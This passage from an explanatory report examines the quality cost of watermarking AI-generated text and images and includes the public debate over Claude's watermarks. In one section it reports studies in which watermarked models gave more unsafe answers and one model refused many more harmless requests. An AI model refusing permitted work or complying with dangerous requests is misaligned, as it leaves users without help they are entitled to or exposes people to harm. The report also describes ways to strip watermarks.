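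The theorem measures quality by the distance between lists of biases, which is a poor substitute for text quality. Adding the same large number to every bias would move a model far from the original by this measure without changing any probability. A second theorem covers detection from text, but it assumes that the adversary alters only the last layer's biases and that enough of the text is highly unpredictable. At ε = 0.3, its guarantee is meaningless for text with fewer than about 125 distinct tokens, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100.

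The weakest part is the assumption about what the adversary lacks. If the original weights are public, anyone can restore them, and someone able to train an equally good model doesn't need the marked one. The assumption also fails for many current models. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral have no biases in the last layer. A provider would have to add some, and a user who noticed them could delete them and recover the original model exactly.

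The experiments used OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, both already old in 2024. With ε at 0.5 or more, the detector caught at least 80% of the smaller model's responses, which were up to 300 tokens long. The researchers imitated an attack by adding more random noise to the larger model's biases. When this noise was as large as the watermark, detection stayed above 80% for ε of at least 0.6. With noise twice as large and ε = 1, the detector still caught at least half of the responses, although a language model grading the text gave it 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. These results support the theorem for attackers who change the model blindly, but most people who modify a model train it further, which changes its behaviour much more effectively.

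### Training a model to imitate watermarked text

A provider can also train a model to write watermarked text by itself. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher, with a red-green watermark applied to its probabilities. Training adjusts the weights of a second copy, the student, so that its probabilities on the same text move closer to the teacher's. After enough training, the student favours the green words under ordinary sampling, and the usual detector works on its output.

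The student has to learn which words are green after each possible context, which quickly becomes too hard as the window gets longer. Xue and colleagues found that, even at δ = 2, the detector could hardly distinguish unmarked text from the output of a model trained on a watermark with a longer window. Most such schemes therefore use one preceding token or none, so the same biases recur often.

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way with δ = 2.3 and a quarter of the vocabulary green. They also developed a version meant to survive merging, which means combining two models' weights, for instance by averaging them. At each training step, they mixed the student's weights with the original model's in random proportions and adjusted the student so that the mixture would reproduce the watermark.

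| Measure | Original | Ordinary imitation | Merge-resistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, English | 3.81 | 5.39 | 5.69 |
| Perplexity, German | 3.98 | 5.66 | 5.59 |
| Perplexity, French | 4.55 | 5.93 | 5.46 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 76.7% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.0% | 42.0% | 42.3% |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.9% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
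| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.0% | 82.5% | 81.9% |

Perplexity rises by 0.9 to 1.9, an increase of up to 50%. Scharff and colleagues call the loss limited and note that scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and MATH stay within about 2 points of the original model's. But scores on ARC and GSM8K fall by 2.5 to 3.4 points.

Most of this loss of quality comes from the red-green watermark itself, since applying it during sampling gave almost the same English perplexity, 5.65. Public weights lower quality mainly by ruling out watermarks that affect the text less. Scharff and colleagues trained student models to imitate two such schemes, Aaronson's rule and the long list of random numbers, which preserve the distribution on average over keys. English perplexity rose to 5.27 and 6.8, respectively, so the students did not preserve the distribution as the original schemes do.

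### How much distortion is really forced

The unavoidable loss is much smaller than these losses. To catch 99% of marked texts while flagging only 1% of the original model's, a watermarked model must diverge from the original by at least 4.5 nats over a whole text, or about 0.02 nats per token in a text of 200 tokens. When all tokens are equally likely, the red-green watermark with the settings above diverges by 0.59 nats per token, about 26 times as much.

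Some newer methods use part of that room. *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds a little random noise to a single weight matrix and uses that noise as the key. The detector calculates how each of those weights would have to change to make the text more likely, then checks whether these changes line up with the noise. For any text written without knowledge of the key, the score follows a standard bell curve, so the false-positive rate can be calculated exactly. When Scharff and colleagues tested GaussMark on the same Llama model, English perplexity rose only from 3.81 to 4.06, and the detector caught 89% of texts at a 1% false-positive rate. One drawback, according to Xue and colleagues, is that the detector needs the prompt as well as the text.

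Xue and colleagues' own method, OpenMark, trains the watermark's rule together with the student so that the student can learn it. On LLaMA3-8B, perplexity rose from 3.6 to 4.2, the detector caught 92% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and scores on four benchmarks fell by at most 0.43 points. But when they watermarked an agent, which reasons and uses tools over several steps, its accuracy fell by 8.4% relative to the unmarked agent. Small changes to each token may add up over a long task in a way that short exam questions don't reveal.

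*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) needs no biases because it changes the matrix in the last layer instead. A secret addition to the matrix makes the model favour a blend of fixed green lists, and the blend varies with the meaning of the text so far. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, the marked Llama-2-7B was statistically indistinguishable from the original. At about the same perplexity and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 99.9% of OpenStamp texts and 87% of those marked with the 2024 scheme.

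OpenStamp's detector uses the ln(q/p) score described above, which has a weaker guarantee than GaussMark's. The ratio of the two models' probabilities averages exactly 1 over texts from the original model, so at most 1% of those texts can have a ratio of 100 or more. But this limit doesn't apply to unmarked text from people or other models, which may score higher. The provider must also keep the original weights private, so OpenStamp cannot mark a model that is already public.

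### What survives further training and merging

People who download a model often fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on their own text. The table gives detection rates for Scharff and colleagues' Llama model at a 1% false-positive rate. All rows except the last are for the merge-resistant version.

| Model | English | German | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 98% | 99% | 96% |
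| Fine-tuned on German | 34% | 17% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| These two merged in equal parts | 47% | 70% | 53% |
| The same merge after ordinary imitation | 35% | 22% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removes most of the watermark signal, especially in the subject the user trained on, even though nobody in this test was trying to remove it. The watermark is easier to detect in the merged model than in either of the two models it combines, probably because each round of fine-tuning disturbed the watermark differently, and averaging reduces those disturbances while keeping what the two models share.

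OpenStamp is also easy to weaken. Shekhar and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models on about two million tokens of web text, a tiny amount for model training. Detection in 64-token texts fell from 94.8% to 28.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 11.6% for Mistral-7B. The fine-tuned models were no worse at predicting a set of reference texts, which is one measure of quality. Rounding the weights to 8 bits, which people do to save memory, hardly affected detection.

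These figures overstate how completely the watermark disappears. Most texts from the fine-tuned models still scored higher than texts from the original model, so a longer text might reach the threshold. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked Llama on instructions and answers. Using texts of 200 tokens, they still detected the watermark in 100% of its news articles and 70% of its answers to instructions, at a 1% false-positive rate.

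A provider can make the watermark last longer by accepting more distortion. When Scharff and colleagues raised δ from 2.0 to 2.5 on a smaller Llama model, detection after an equal merge with the original rose from 60% to 88%, but perplexity rose from 6.3 to 7.2. No one knows how much distortion a durable watermark requires, because the proofs give no useful guarantee for fine-tuning. The 2024 theorem for text covers only changes to biases. Shekhar and colleagues derived an upper limit on the share of marked texts that a detector would miss after any change of a given size to the model's scores, but the limit was 100% in all eight cases they tested.

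## Is the cost lower for images, audio and video?

Images usually leave more room for a watermark than text does. A provider can hide the signal in the random numbers an image model starts from, which need not lower the quality of any single picture. It can also alter the finished picture too slightly for people to notice. With the first method, reusing a key can still make the pictures less varied, and editing a picture can defeat both methods.

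### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers mix more and more random noise into real images until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each stage. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes part of the noise the network estimates, repeating this removal step often about 50 times. The user's prompt steers the estimates.

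Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that researchers often use for watermark tests, works on a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers (4 × 64 × 64). Each number starts as random noise, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A sampler removes the noise, and a decoder expands the result into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. With a common class of samplers, nothing else is random, so the same starting numbers and prompt always give the same picture.

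The signs of these starting numbers alone hold 16,384 bits of randomness, while a paragraph of 200 tokens might hold 200 bits. The randomness in the signs is also easier to use because it doesn't depend on the prompt. Every starting number follows the same bell curve centered on zero, so each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative.

To find the signal, the detector runs the process backwards, adding the estimated noise at each step. This inversion is only approximate, because the detector assumes that the estimate hardly changes from one step to the next and normally doesn't have the prompt. But an approximate result is enough. If the detector knows which signs to expect and gets a fraction e of them wrong, its score averages 128(1 − 2e) standard deviations above chance, by the same formula as for flipped bits in text. Even with 40% of the signs wrong, the average is about 26 standard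 deviations above chance.

### Writing a pattern into the noise

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) puts a fixed pattern into the starting noise. The method applies the Fourier transform, which rewrites the noise array as a sum of waves, with the slowest waves at the centre. It replaces the values near the centre with rings, each with a constant value, then converts the array back and generates the picture as usual. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, but this leaves the rings unchanged.

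The model now starts from noise that differs slightly from what it saw in training. Wen and colleagues measured the effect with FID, which compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a reference set (lower is better). Stable Diffusion scored 25.29 without a watermark, 25.93 with rings and 26.56 when every value in the pattern was zero. It scored only 25.47 with values drawn at random from a bell curve, which look most like ordinary noise.

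The random pattern was much less robust, however. After a 75-degree rotation, a marked picture scored higher than an unmarked one only 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing, compared with 99% for zeros and 94% for rings. Tree-Ring therefore has the same kind of tradeoff as the red-green watermark.

### Choosing a side of the bell curve

Gaussian Shading avoids this tradeoff for a single picture. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Shading*, describe the following steps:

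1. The provider copies a 256-bit message 64 times, which gives one bit for each of the 16,384 starting numbers.
2. It encrypts these bits with the key, so that they look like coin tosses.
3. For each starting number, the encrypted bit b selects the lower or the upper half of the bell curve, and an ordinary random number u between 0 and 1 selects a place within that half.

The starting number is

$$z = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{u+b}{2}\right),$$

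where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose b is 1 and u is 0.37. Then (0.37 + 1)/2 is 0.685, and 68.5% of the bell curve lies below 0.48, so z is 0.48. If b were 0, the same u would give 0.185 and z would be −0.90.

A bit of 1 doubles the density of every positive number and rules out the negative ones, while a bit of 0 does the reverse. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a positive number with density f(z) on the bell curve has an overall density of ½ × 2f(z) + ½ × 0 = f(z). The same holds for negative numbers. The starting noise and the picture therefore have the same distributions as they would without the watermark, as long as nobody can tell the encrypted bits from random ones.

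The detector computes 2Φ(z) from each recovered number and rounds down to get the bit. If inversion returns 0.31 instead of 0.48, the result is 1.24 and the bit is still 1. If it returns −0.05, the result is 0.96 and the bit is wrongly read as 0. After decryption, the detector takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each message bit.

At a false-positive rate of one in a million, Yang and colleagues' detector recognised every unedited picture. Across nine kinds of damage, such as heavy compression, cropping and blurring, it recognised more than 99% of pictures on average, compared with about 90% for Tree-Ring.

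### Many pictures with the same key

When Gaussian Shading uses one key and one message, it fixes the signs of the 16,384 starting numbers, so only their sizes vary from picture to picture. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts and used LPIPS, a score from a neural network, to measure how different they looked. The average difference between two pictures fell from 0.757 without a watermark to 0.650 with Gaussian Shading, and people could easily see the loss of variety.

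Yang and colleagues found no change in FID, a score that reflects variety as well as quality. According to Gunn and colleagues, the code for that test drew a new key for every picture. That prevents the loss of variety, but a provider would have to keep track of all the keys and try each one when checking a picture.

Gunn and colleagues instead use a pseudorandom code, whose codewords look random without the key. They draw a new codeword for each picture, so the same key can mark many pictures without repeating a pattern. The codeword sets the signs, and ordinary random numbers set the sizes. The table gives FID scores for sets of 500 pictures, measured against 8,000 unmarked pictures from the same model. Even an unmarked set scores 63.5, probably because 500 is a small sample.

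| Watermark | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5 |
| Pseudorandom code | 63.7 |
| StegaStamp (alters the finished picture) | 66.9 |
| Tree-Ring | 68.7 |
| Gaussian Shading, one key | 69.9 |

The difference between the first two rows is within the margin of error. Pictures made with the code were also as varied as unmarked ones, with an LPIPS score of 0.759 for both. Gunn and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked pictures to recognise the mark without the key. It learned to recognise every other scheme in the test perfectly, but when the mark came from the code, it did no better than guessing on new pictures.

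This is weaker than a proof of undetectability, because the code in these tests uses parity checks on only three positions each, and a determined outsider could find those checks by searching. Gunn and colleagues warn against relying on their settings where undetectability is critical.

The code also tolerates fewer errors. With a known pattern, a detector can get 48% of the signs wrong and still score four standard deviations above chance. With the code, the signal from a three-position parity check shrinks with the cube of 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of signs that are wrong. Even with as many checks as signs, a detector that only counted successful checks could get no more than about 34% of the signs wrong and still reach the same score. *T2SMark* (2025) reports that common inversion errors can defeat the code. Gunn and colleagues got better results, partly because they used a more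 accurate inversion method and gave more weight to the numbers whose signs were most certain. In their tests, compression severe enough to visibly blur the picture reduced detection from 100% to 94%, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Several newer schemes are designed to keep the pictures varied and the watermark robust. T2SMark hides a new random key in the noise of each picture and encrypts the message with that key, much as Christ and colleagues use the start of a text as a seed. *Gaussian Shading++* (2025) puts a 32-bit seed into a pseudorandom code. *ShapeMark* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) stores the message in the structure of the noise instead of in single values, and shuffles the positions for variety.

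*Hidden in the Noise* (Arabi, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) uses a large stock of secret starting arrays and picks one at random for each picture, as Mistral does with keyrings. The detector compares the recovered noise with the arrays in the stock. An unrelated array would pass the threshold less than once in 10¹⁹ comparisons, so the stock can be very large. A larger stock takes longer to search, so the method shortens the search by sorting the arrays into groups and marking each group with a Fourier pattern.

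### Marking the finished picture

Google took a different approach for SynthID-Image, which it uses on all its AI-generated pictures. The system changes the pixels after the model has finished (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). One detector can therefore cover pictures from many models, and it needs no inversion. Variety doesn't suffer because the model works as usual. But every picture changes a little, and Gowal and colleagues call such marks "inherently lossy".

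Google trains two neural networks together, an encoder f that adds the mark and a decoder g that looks for it. Training minimises the average of

$$\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon.$$

Here x is a picture and τ is a random edit, such as a crop. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second for reporting one in an unmarked picture. The distance d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A larger ε makes the mark more robust but also more visible, so ε has the same role as δ in the red-green watermark.

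Whether this lowers quality depends on what people can see. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, and seven rival watermarks on 1,000 generated pictures, including difficult cases such as black-and-white photographs and drawings with large areas of one colour. Raters saw either the marked or the unmarked picture and looked for flaws. Each watermark received 10,000 ratings, half of them for marked pictures. SynthID-O increased the rate of reported flaws least, and StegaStamp increased it most.

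Human raters were necessary because automatic measures can be misleading. Two of the rivals, TrustMark-Q and an early version of VideoSeal, did well on computed scores but poorly with raters. During development, Google's team also compared marked and original pictures side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was usually a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

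A study of this size can miss rare damage. If raters reported flaws in 20% of unmarked pictures, chance could shift the difference between two sets of 5,000 ratings by about 1.6 percentage points. Google says more than 180 billion items now carry SynthID marks (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). A visible flaw in one item per thousand would affect 180 million of them.

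To test detection, Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common edits, including crops, rotations, filters, compression and added text, to 10,000 photographs. The table compares SynthID-O with StegaStamp and with Meta's WAM and VideoSeal watermarks, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 91% | 89% | 72% |
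| All 30, greatest strength | 99.7% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| Combined edits, greatest strength | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27% |

StegaStamp was the most visible watermark but had the lowest detection rates in this table. It withstood noise and compression almost perfectly, but failed after most changes of shape or position. Distorting a picture more doesn't help much against edits that the decoder hasn't learned to handle. The comparison favours Google, which chose the edits and trained its networks to withstand similar ones. Google also measured detection on photographs of 512 × 512 pixels and quality on generated pictures nine times that size, so the two results come from different images.

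A logo or a nearly uniform picture has little detail in which to hide a pixel watermark, just as predictable text leaves little room for one. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider can leave such pictures unmarked. This protects their quality but gives up detection, as with short answers from a language model.

### Audio and video

Both approaches extend to other media. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes SynthID's use on audio and video. SynthID alters the waveform of a sound recording and the frames of a video. In a video, the detector can combine evidence from many frames. If 240 frames (ten seconds of film) carried equally strong and independent evidence, each could have a signal about 15 times weaker than a single picture would need. The real gain is probably smaller, because neighbouring frames are similar and compression affects them in much the same way.

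A video model that starts from noise can use the same watermarking methods as an image model, and has the same problem with keys. *SIGMark* (2026) points out that a fixed key and message would give every video the same pattern of signs in its starting noise. It therefore uses pseudorandom codes, as Gunn and colleagues do for images.

### Which limits carry over from text

Reusing a key can reduce variety, and it can also expose the watermark. Arabi and colleagues note that the average of many pictures made from the same noise may differ from the average of unmarked ones. An attacker can use the difference to remove the mark or forge it on other pictures. Pixel marks can have this weakness too, even though they don't affect variety. Google trains SynthID-Image to produce a pattern that depends on each picture's content, to make the mark harder to copy.

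Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading put their marks in the starting noise, so the detector has to run the sampler backwards to find them. A provider that gets better pictures from a sampler that can't be inverted this way would have to give it up or adapt the watermark. Inversion also becomes less accurate when the model is set to follow the prompt more strictly, because the detector doesn't know the prompt, although Wen and colleagues could still detect the Tree-Ring mark at high settings.

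Edits that preserve quality remain a threat, because the impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies to pictures as well as text. Yang and colleagues recovered the starting numbers of marked pictures, flipped some of their signs and generated the pictures again. The mark survived when they flipped fewer than 40% of the signs, and flipping a high share changed the picture significantly. This protects the mark when a picture's exact content matters, but someone who needs only a good illustration can accept a different one. Detection can also fail when the picture stays the same. In Francati and colleagues' example, an edit changed 48% of the hidden bits. A detector with a known pattern of 16,384 signs could just find the mark after that edit, but one that relied on three-sign parity checks could not.

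Removing a mark is easier for someone who can check whether it is gone. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Someone editing a marked picture can now upload each version and stop as soon as the detector no longer finds the mark, which keeps the damage to the picture small. Gowal and colleagues list limiting the number of queries as one defence.

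## What have tests on working systems found about quality and speed?

Before adopting the SynthID-Text watermark, Google used a watermarked model to answer some of the requests to its Gemini chatbot and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on marked and unmarked answers. The analysis covered about 20 million responses, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024).

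The technology writer John Gruber considers the test worthless but quotes its results in *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, a post on his blog, Daring Fireball. With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percentage points higher and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 points lower. These differences should be the same size because both rates are shares of the same clicks, and rounding probably explains why they aren't. Neither difference was statistically significant.

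### How small a loss the tests could have caught

A result like this means little unless the test was precise enough to detect a loss. That depends on the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and most people probably click neither. The table assumes that half of the clicks were on marked answers and that users liked 80% of the answers they rated. It shows the smallest change in the thumbs-up rate that Google would have had an 80% chance of detecting.

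| Share of the 20 million responses that users rated | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| All | 0.05 points |
| 10% | 0.16 points |
| 1% | 0.5 points |

Even in the last row, Google would probably have noticed one extra complaint in every 200 ratings. But an average over all traffic can hide a loss in a small part of it. If 5% of the ratings were for answers to programming questions, and the watermark lowered approval of those answers by one percentage point, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.05 points.

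Gruber objects instead that ratings can miss a small loss of quality. If a chatbot listed mango and bananas as its favourite fruits when pineapple would have been the better word, he wouldn't click thumbs-down. He is right that a larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because more clicks reduce noise but don't measure a loss that never changes how anyone clicks. He goes too far when he reads Google's word "negligible" as an admission that the text is slightly worse, since the tiny differences happened to favour the watermark.

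Google's rating study comes closer to testing word choice. Raters compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and, according to Anthropic's summary, saw no difference in quality. Anthropic doesn't give the study's size, which affects how small a difference it could detect. If the two answers were equally good, each would be expected to get half the votes. A study with n votes has an 80% chance of detecting a preference that differs from 50% by about 140/√n percentage points. With 1,000 votes, it could detect a split of about 54 to 46, but detecting a split of 51 to 49 would take nearly 20,000. Ties would increase the number of votes needed.

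Meta's study of its TextSeal watermark had 6,000 such comparisons in five languages, and Sander and colleagues report no perceptible difference in quality. By the same formula, the smallest split the study could detect was about 52 to 48 overall, or about 54 to 46 in any one language if the comparisons were spread evenly. Meta also found that accuracy held up across 12 benchmarks, apart from small differences such as the missing Python imports in the coding tests. OpenAI and Mistral found no meaningful loss from their own schemes either.

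All of these companies tested watermarks that leave each token's distribution unchanged on average over keys, so in theory users should notice no difference in a single answer. The tests are still useful for checking that the watermarks were programmed correctly. They also suggest that the repetition caused by reused random numbers is too rare to bother people in ordinary conversation.

### The argument over Claude

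Anthropic relied on Google's tests in August 2026, when it announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. The first worries were about false suspicion, though the argument soon turned to quality. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who used Claude only to tidy up or translate their own drafts might end up with text marked as AI-generated.

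Anthropic had promised on its help page that the watermark didn't change the meaning, quality or readability of a response. Gruber saw no way to keep that promise except by hiding invisible characters between the words, so he guessed that Anthropic would do that. When Anthropic explained a few days later that the watermark was in the choice of words, he felt deceived. Anthropic also said that internal tests had shown no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gave no figures.

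Gruber mainly argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He accepts that speed and cost limit how well a model can write, since he benefits from both, but within those limits he wants the best word at every point. He reasons that a watermark makes the text worse by definition, because it must sometimes make the best word less likely and a worse one more likely, and that the only open question is how much worse.

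This compares the watermarked model with one that always picks the best word, but no such model was on offer. Even without a watermark, Claude draws its words at random. In the weather example, where "grey" has a 50% chance, an unmarked model writes something else half the time. With a distortion-free watermark, some keys make "windy" much more likely and others much less, but averaged across keys it still appears 20% of the time. A writer who wants the most likely word every time can set the temperature to 0, at the risk of degenerate text.

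Still, Gruber is right that word probabilities change under the key in use, a point Anthropic plays down. He quotes Google's description that SynthID "adjusts these probability scores", which is accurate for a single key. His comparison with green and red word lists is also fairly close, except that only SynthID-Text's adjustments cancel out across keys.

He also objects on principle to anything besides his own needs influencing text written for him. Rating studies can't resolve that objection. The only reply is that an unmarked model also chooses words using a random number that has nothing to do with his needs.

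The programmer Daniel Jalkut made roughly this reply. Keyvan quotes Jalkut's comparison with a random number generator that reverses the digits of every number it produces. The reversed numbers are just as random, so a program that uses them behaves no differently. Gruber answered that he hoped the same was true of watermarks and thought it possible, but "highly unlikely".

Jalkut's comparison to a generator that reverses digits works well for a single answer but fails when someone asks again. That generator still produces a fresh number for every draw, whereas a keyed function returns the same number whenever the preceding few words are the same. Another comparison from the debate, swapping two faces of a die, has the same flaw. A die that always shows a four after a two and a five would be a better comparison.

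Keyvan notes that the tests Anthropic cites covered single responses, although people use chatbots in long conversations and often ask for another version. He also points to a "diversity/detectability trade-off" described in the supplement to Google's paper. The watermark makes several answers to the same prompt more alike, and Google's researchers acknowledge that this could lower the overall quality of a system that generates many responses and picks the best. Keyvan could not find a test of this effect on human readers.

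The consultant Natzir Turrado ran a small experiment that reproduced SynthID-Text on an open-weight model, using the settings from the SynthID-Text paper. He gave the model the same prompt five times, asking for a description of a memorable visit to a seaside town. Four of the watermarked answers opened almost identically, with a heart that still sings or dances at the memory. Three of the unwatermarked answers opened in different ways. The difference is in the expected direction, but five answers to one prompt under one key are very little evidence. If an unwatermarked model used its most common opening half the time, that opening would appear in at least four of five answers about 19% of the time by chance.

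In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke describes a quiz that tests whether readers can spot a watermark. It has ten questions, each with three answers from a Qwen3 model, one of them watermarked with SynthID-Text. A reader who guesses will be right a third of the time. Readers aren't asked which answer is best, but they could pick out the marked answers if the watermark visibly damaged the writing. The quiz has only ten marked answers, though, and readers see only one per question, so they can't notice a loss of variety among marked answers to the same question.

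404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* took the complaint further, arguing that AI companies treat words as interchangeable and have no idea how to judge writing. This seems unfair to Google and Meta, which asked human readers to rate their text. The worry is more reasonable for Anthropic's internal tests. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic measured creativity or how many texts it compared, so they can't tell whether it would have noticed a small loss. A loss of variety would also matter most in creative writing, and a test that scored stories one at a time could have missed it.

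Anthropic's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its statement that watermarking "does not impact the quality of Claude's output". It supports only the narrower claim that the average answer is about as good as before, and even that depends on Claude's watermark being similar to the one Google tested. Anthropic says that its watermark, like Google's, changes only the source of the randomness, but it hasn't published the exact settings. The narrower claim also doesn't cover sets of answers to the same prompt, where Google's researchers expect an effect.

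Anthropic also writes that the watermark isn't applied where an exact output is required, as after "2 + 2 =". This is effectively true when the model is certain. But a sampling rule like SynthID-Text's takes into account only the probabilities, not whether a choice matters. If a model gives the right function name an 80% chance and a wrong one 20%, the watermark key still influences which name is chosen.

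### Studies that found harm

Most reports of harm concern schemes that change the model's probabilities on average. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi tested a family of these schemes in 2024. They found that accuracy fell by 10–20% on classification tasks and performance fell by 5–15% on tasks that require longer text, according to *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025). Such watermarks are poorly suited to classification because the answer may be a single word, and the answer is wrong if the watermark makes the model choose a different one.

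Verma and colleagues examined whether watermarks weaken a model's alignment, damage that ordinary quality scores might miss. Alignment is training a model to be helpful and truthful and to refuse dangerous requests, and a watermark changes the sampling after that training is complete. The researchers tested the red-green watermark and Aaronson's rule, mainly on four models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, at a temperature of 1. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 3,819 prompts and how often they refused 680 harmless ones, such as how to kill a Python process. A language model graded truthfulness from 0 to 5.

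Truthfulness fell in all four models under both the red-green watermark and Aaronson's rule, and it fell more under red-green. The effects on safety varied. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but only because it became more cautious about everything. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% with red-green and by 43.5% with Aaronson's rule. In Qwen2-7B, these refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1%, respectively, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also became less safe, but their refusals of harmless requests hardly changed.

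The red-green results are plausible. In Verma and colleagues' printed examples, δ is 2 and a quarter of the vocabulary is green, which raises an option with a 1% chance to about 2% on average. If a well-trained model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, the watermark could roughly double how often it complies. By the same arithmetic, the model should refuse harmless requests more often, since refusing is the rare option there. Verma and colleagues add that the lists are made without regard to meaning, so a word such as "authorities" may be red just when the model needs it to refuse, while "ingredients" is green.

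The results for Aaronson's rule are more puzzling, because averaged over keys, it gives every token the same probability as the model does. Verma and colleagues say that the rule constrains the randomness and so leads the model to a different answer. But a different answer is as likely to be better as worse, so that alone shouldn't lower the average quality.

The way answers begin may explain this. The first few words, such as "I cannot" or "Sure", often determine whether a model refuses. Both watermarks compute their random numbers from the preceding tokens, which at the start of an answer are usually formatting marks that don't depend on what the user asked. With a short window and a single key, the first word of every answer would get the same random numbers. The effects then wouldn't average out over 680 prompts, and one unlucky key could make a model overcautious on most of them. This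 would also explain why the direction differed from model to model, since each has its own vocabulary and formatting. Repeating the tests with many keys would show whether this explanation is right.

If it is, the finding matters for providers even though it doesn't contradict the theory. A company that uses one key for years has drawn a key only once, and that draw affects every user. A provider could guard against a bad draw by leaving the first few words unmarked, or by running its safety tests with the key it intends to use.

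The fall in truthfulness is harder to explain by an unlucky key, because it appeared in every model. Part of the fall may come from reusing the same numbers when a phrase recurs, which can make an answer repetitive. In the Qwen2.5 family, truthfulness fell at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger models' safety was less sensitive to the red-green watermark but more sensitive to Aaronson's rule.

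### Choosing the best of several marked answers

Verma and colleagues propose a remedy they call alignment resampling, which leaves the watermark unchanged. The model writes two to four watermarked answers, a reward model trained on human preferences scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the better of two answers beats the average by 0.56 standard deviations, and the best of four by 1.03. Generating a second answer and keeping the better one therefore fully offsets a watermark that lowers scores by less than half a standard deviation. Each further answer helps less, because the gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers. In the tests, choosing the best of four answers restored truthfulness to at least the unmarked level in all four models.

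This comparison favors the watermark, however, because it sets the best of four watermarked answers against a single unmarked one. The provider uses extra computation to make up for the lost quality, but the watermark still causes the loss. With the same computation, an unmarked model could also submit the best of four answers, and it would do better than the watermarked model.

Aaronson's rule needs a change before the remedy can work at all, because a fixed key makes every draft identical. Verma and colleagues therefore use the keyed numbers only to adjust the odds and then draw the token with ordinary random numbers. Write G for the value −ln(−ln r), where r is a token's keyed number. The original rule picks the token with the highest ln p + G. The modified rule gives each token i a chance of

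$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{G_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{G_j}}.$$

The drafts now differ, but the rule is no longer distortion-free. Averaged over keys, a token with a 90% chance falls to 81.6%, and the 10% alternative rises to 18.4%. When the choice is 99% to 1%, the unlikely token rises to about 3.7%, compared with 2.3% under the red-green watermark at δ = 2 with half the vocabulary green. The modified rule therefore distorts predictable text more than the red-green watermark, which distortion-free schemes were supposed to improve on, and the reward model has to make up for some of the extra distortion. A provider could avoid this problem by using SynthID-Text or one of the newer schemes that keep private randomness without distorting the average.

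Choosing the draft with the lowest perplexity takes less compute than running a reward model, but it improved the reward score only a little for Aaronson's rule and not at all for the red-green watermark, however many drafts the model wrote. A fluent answer can be unsafe or false, which is a good reason to distrust claims that a watermark is harmless when they depend on perplexity alone.

Picking the best draft barely made the watermark harder to detect. On Llama, the share of marked texts that the detector missed rose from 2.5% to 3.3% for Aaronson's rule and stayed near 6.5% for the red-green rule. But these tests allowed false-positive rates between 4% and 10%, which would be far too high for most real uses.

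### Speed and speculative decoding

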